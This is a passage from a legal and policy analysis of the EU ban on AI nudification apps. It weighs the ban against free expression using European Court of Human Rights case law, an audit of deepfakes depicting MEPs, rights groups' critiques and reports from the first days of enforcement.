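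The court would probably accept that the law is clear enough. It lists the body parts. The phrase "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is vaguer, but the preamble gives examples and the Commission has published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The aim is legitimate too, since the ban protects the rights of others. The preamble lists these rights, including dignity, physical and mental integrity, private life and equality between women and men. It mentions freedom of expression only as something the ban restricts. Like Minnesota's lawyers, the EU's legislators did not argue that the ban protects the target's speech.

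The developer could argue that the restriction is unnecessary because the state could punish users instead, but many users are untraceable. Removing pictures on request would help the reporter only after people had seen hers, and a label would not spare her the humiliation. The satirist loses only the photorealistic nude. She may still draw the minister naked, give him a physically impossible body, or show him realistically in his underpants, which EU law permits though a cautious editor might still refuse.

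The European Court of Human Rights has considered a case similar to the satirist's. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), a former politician had sued over a painting by Otto Mühl that showed him and other public figures in sexual positions, with heads cut from newspaper photographs and painted naked bodies. Austrian courts had forbidden an artists' association to exhibit it. The Court ruled for the association by four votes to three, because the picture was plainly a caricature and satire naturally exaggerates. An AI-made copy of Mühl's painting would fall outside the EU ban because nobody would find the bodies credible, but the satirist's photorealistic picture of a minister falls within it.

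The minister's picture is the hard case because politicians have to tolerate more than private people do and the satirist is making a political point. But the realism makes the picture much more intrusive and adds little to that point, so a court would probably uphold the ban. The Austrian vote was close, so other judges might disagree.

The picture of the reporter is an easy case even without considering her speech, because the man has no idea to express that requires showing her naked. Because she is a journalist, *Ismayilova* would also let the court treat the picture as an attack on her freedom of expression. This strengthens her case, but she would win without it. The same argument does little for the minister, who has a public platform and whom nobody is trying to stop from speaking.

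The target's speech would matter most where the privacy claim is weak. The claim would be weak, for example, if judges accepted the defence in Asato's suit that the pictures were obviously fake. Even then, a judge could find that someone had used such a picture to punish a reporter for her work.

How much weight this deserves in general depends on how many speakers the tools affect. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 46 of the women, or one in six, are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight, about 3% of the women in the Parliament, had manipulated sexual images of them still online. Many of the others appeared on "gateway" sites, which link to a nudification app beside a politician's biography or portrait, or in search results for material that may have been removed or never existed.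 The gateway sites are disturbing and suggest demand for such images. But the audit counted exposure, so it cannot show whether any of these women spoke less.

### Objections to balancing

American lawyers often distrust this method because the answer depends on who is weighing. Three of the seven judges in the Austrian case would have barred the painting from exhibition. The preamble to the EU ban calls it proportionate, but that is the lawmakers' judgement of their own law, and no court has yet tested it. American judges also weigh interests when they decide whether a state's aim is compelling and whether a milder law would work, but they start with a strong presumption in favour of the speaker.

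The EU ban gives officials discretion mainly in judging safeguards. An official who dislikes a company could call its filter inadequate, and only an expensive lawsuit would settle the point. But the ban's list of body parts leaves officials little room to punish an opinion, much less than California's test of whether a fake might harm a candidate's prospects.

Positive obligations carry a greater danger. If states must let people speak "without fear", a minister could say that hostile editorials frighten him. *Ismayilova* offers some protection against this, because the Court also insisted on room for ideas that irritate or shock, and because the case centred on a threat and secret filming. But the judges added that newspaper articles had "further compounded the situation". Some of those articles contained sexual smears. One also accused Ismayilova of unprofessional, biased reporting, which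 is ordinary criticism of a journalist, and the judges did not separate the two in that passage. The claim that harm to speakers could stretch to cover criticism therefore has some basis in the judgment. A state can avoid the problem as the EU did, by defining the forbidden material by what it shows rather than by its effect on the target.

Rights groups have criticised the law that contains the ban more than the ban itself. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the European digital rights network EDRi, objects that the amending law as a whole weakens the AI Act. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that contributed to that analysis, supports the ban. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief written before the final text, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) cite a "silencing effect" on women that limits democratic participation. They also warned that any safeguard can be circumvented, and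 that strict liability would damage open-source development. The final text largely meets that concern.

One of their proposals would have restricted speech more than the ban does, by requiring image-editing apps to obtain the consent of every real person depicted, clothed or not, except where artistic freedom or satire applied. An app would then have to recognise satire before it could show a president in a clown suit without consent. The EU adopted neither this rule nor an express exception for satire, which would help in cases like the finance minister's picture.

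### The first days of enforcement

On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It made these requests under the Digital Services Act, an older law about platforms. By 4 December, no one had been fined under the ban itself.

In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found nine of the biggest nudifier sites still online. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the leading sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, and that the one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

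Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that researchers tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a woman, and that eight removed some of her clothes and six undressed her completely without payment. The woman did not exist, so these pictures probably broke no rule about identifiable people. But the sites could not detect this, because their only check was a box in which users confirmed that they had consent.

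Enforcement will also affect whether the ban is proportionate, though three days is too short a time to judge the law. In Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the law in the European Parliament, says that most providers already block such images and that their costs will be "minimal". If she is right, the ban barely restricts satirists who use mainstream tools, and nearly all of its benefit has to come from enforcing it against sites that don't comply. A court may find the restriction harder to justify if those sites stay online.
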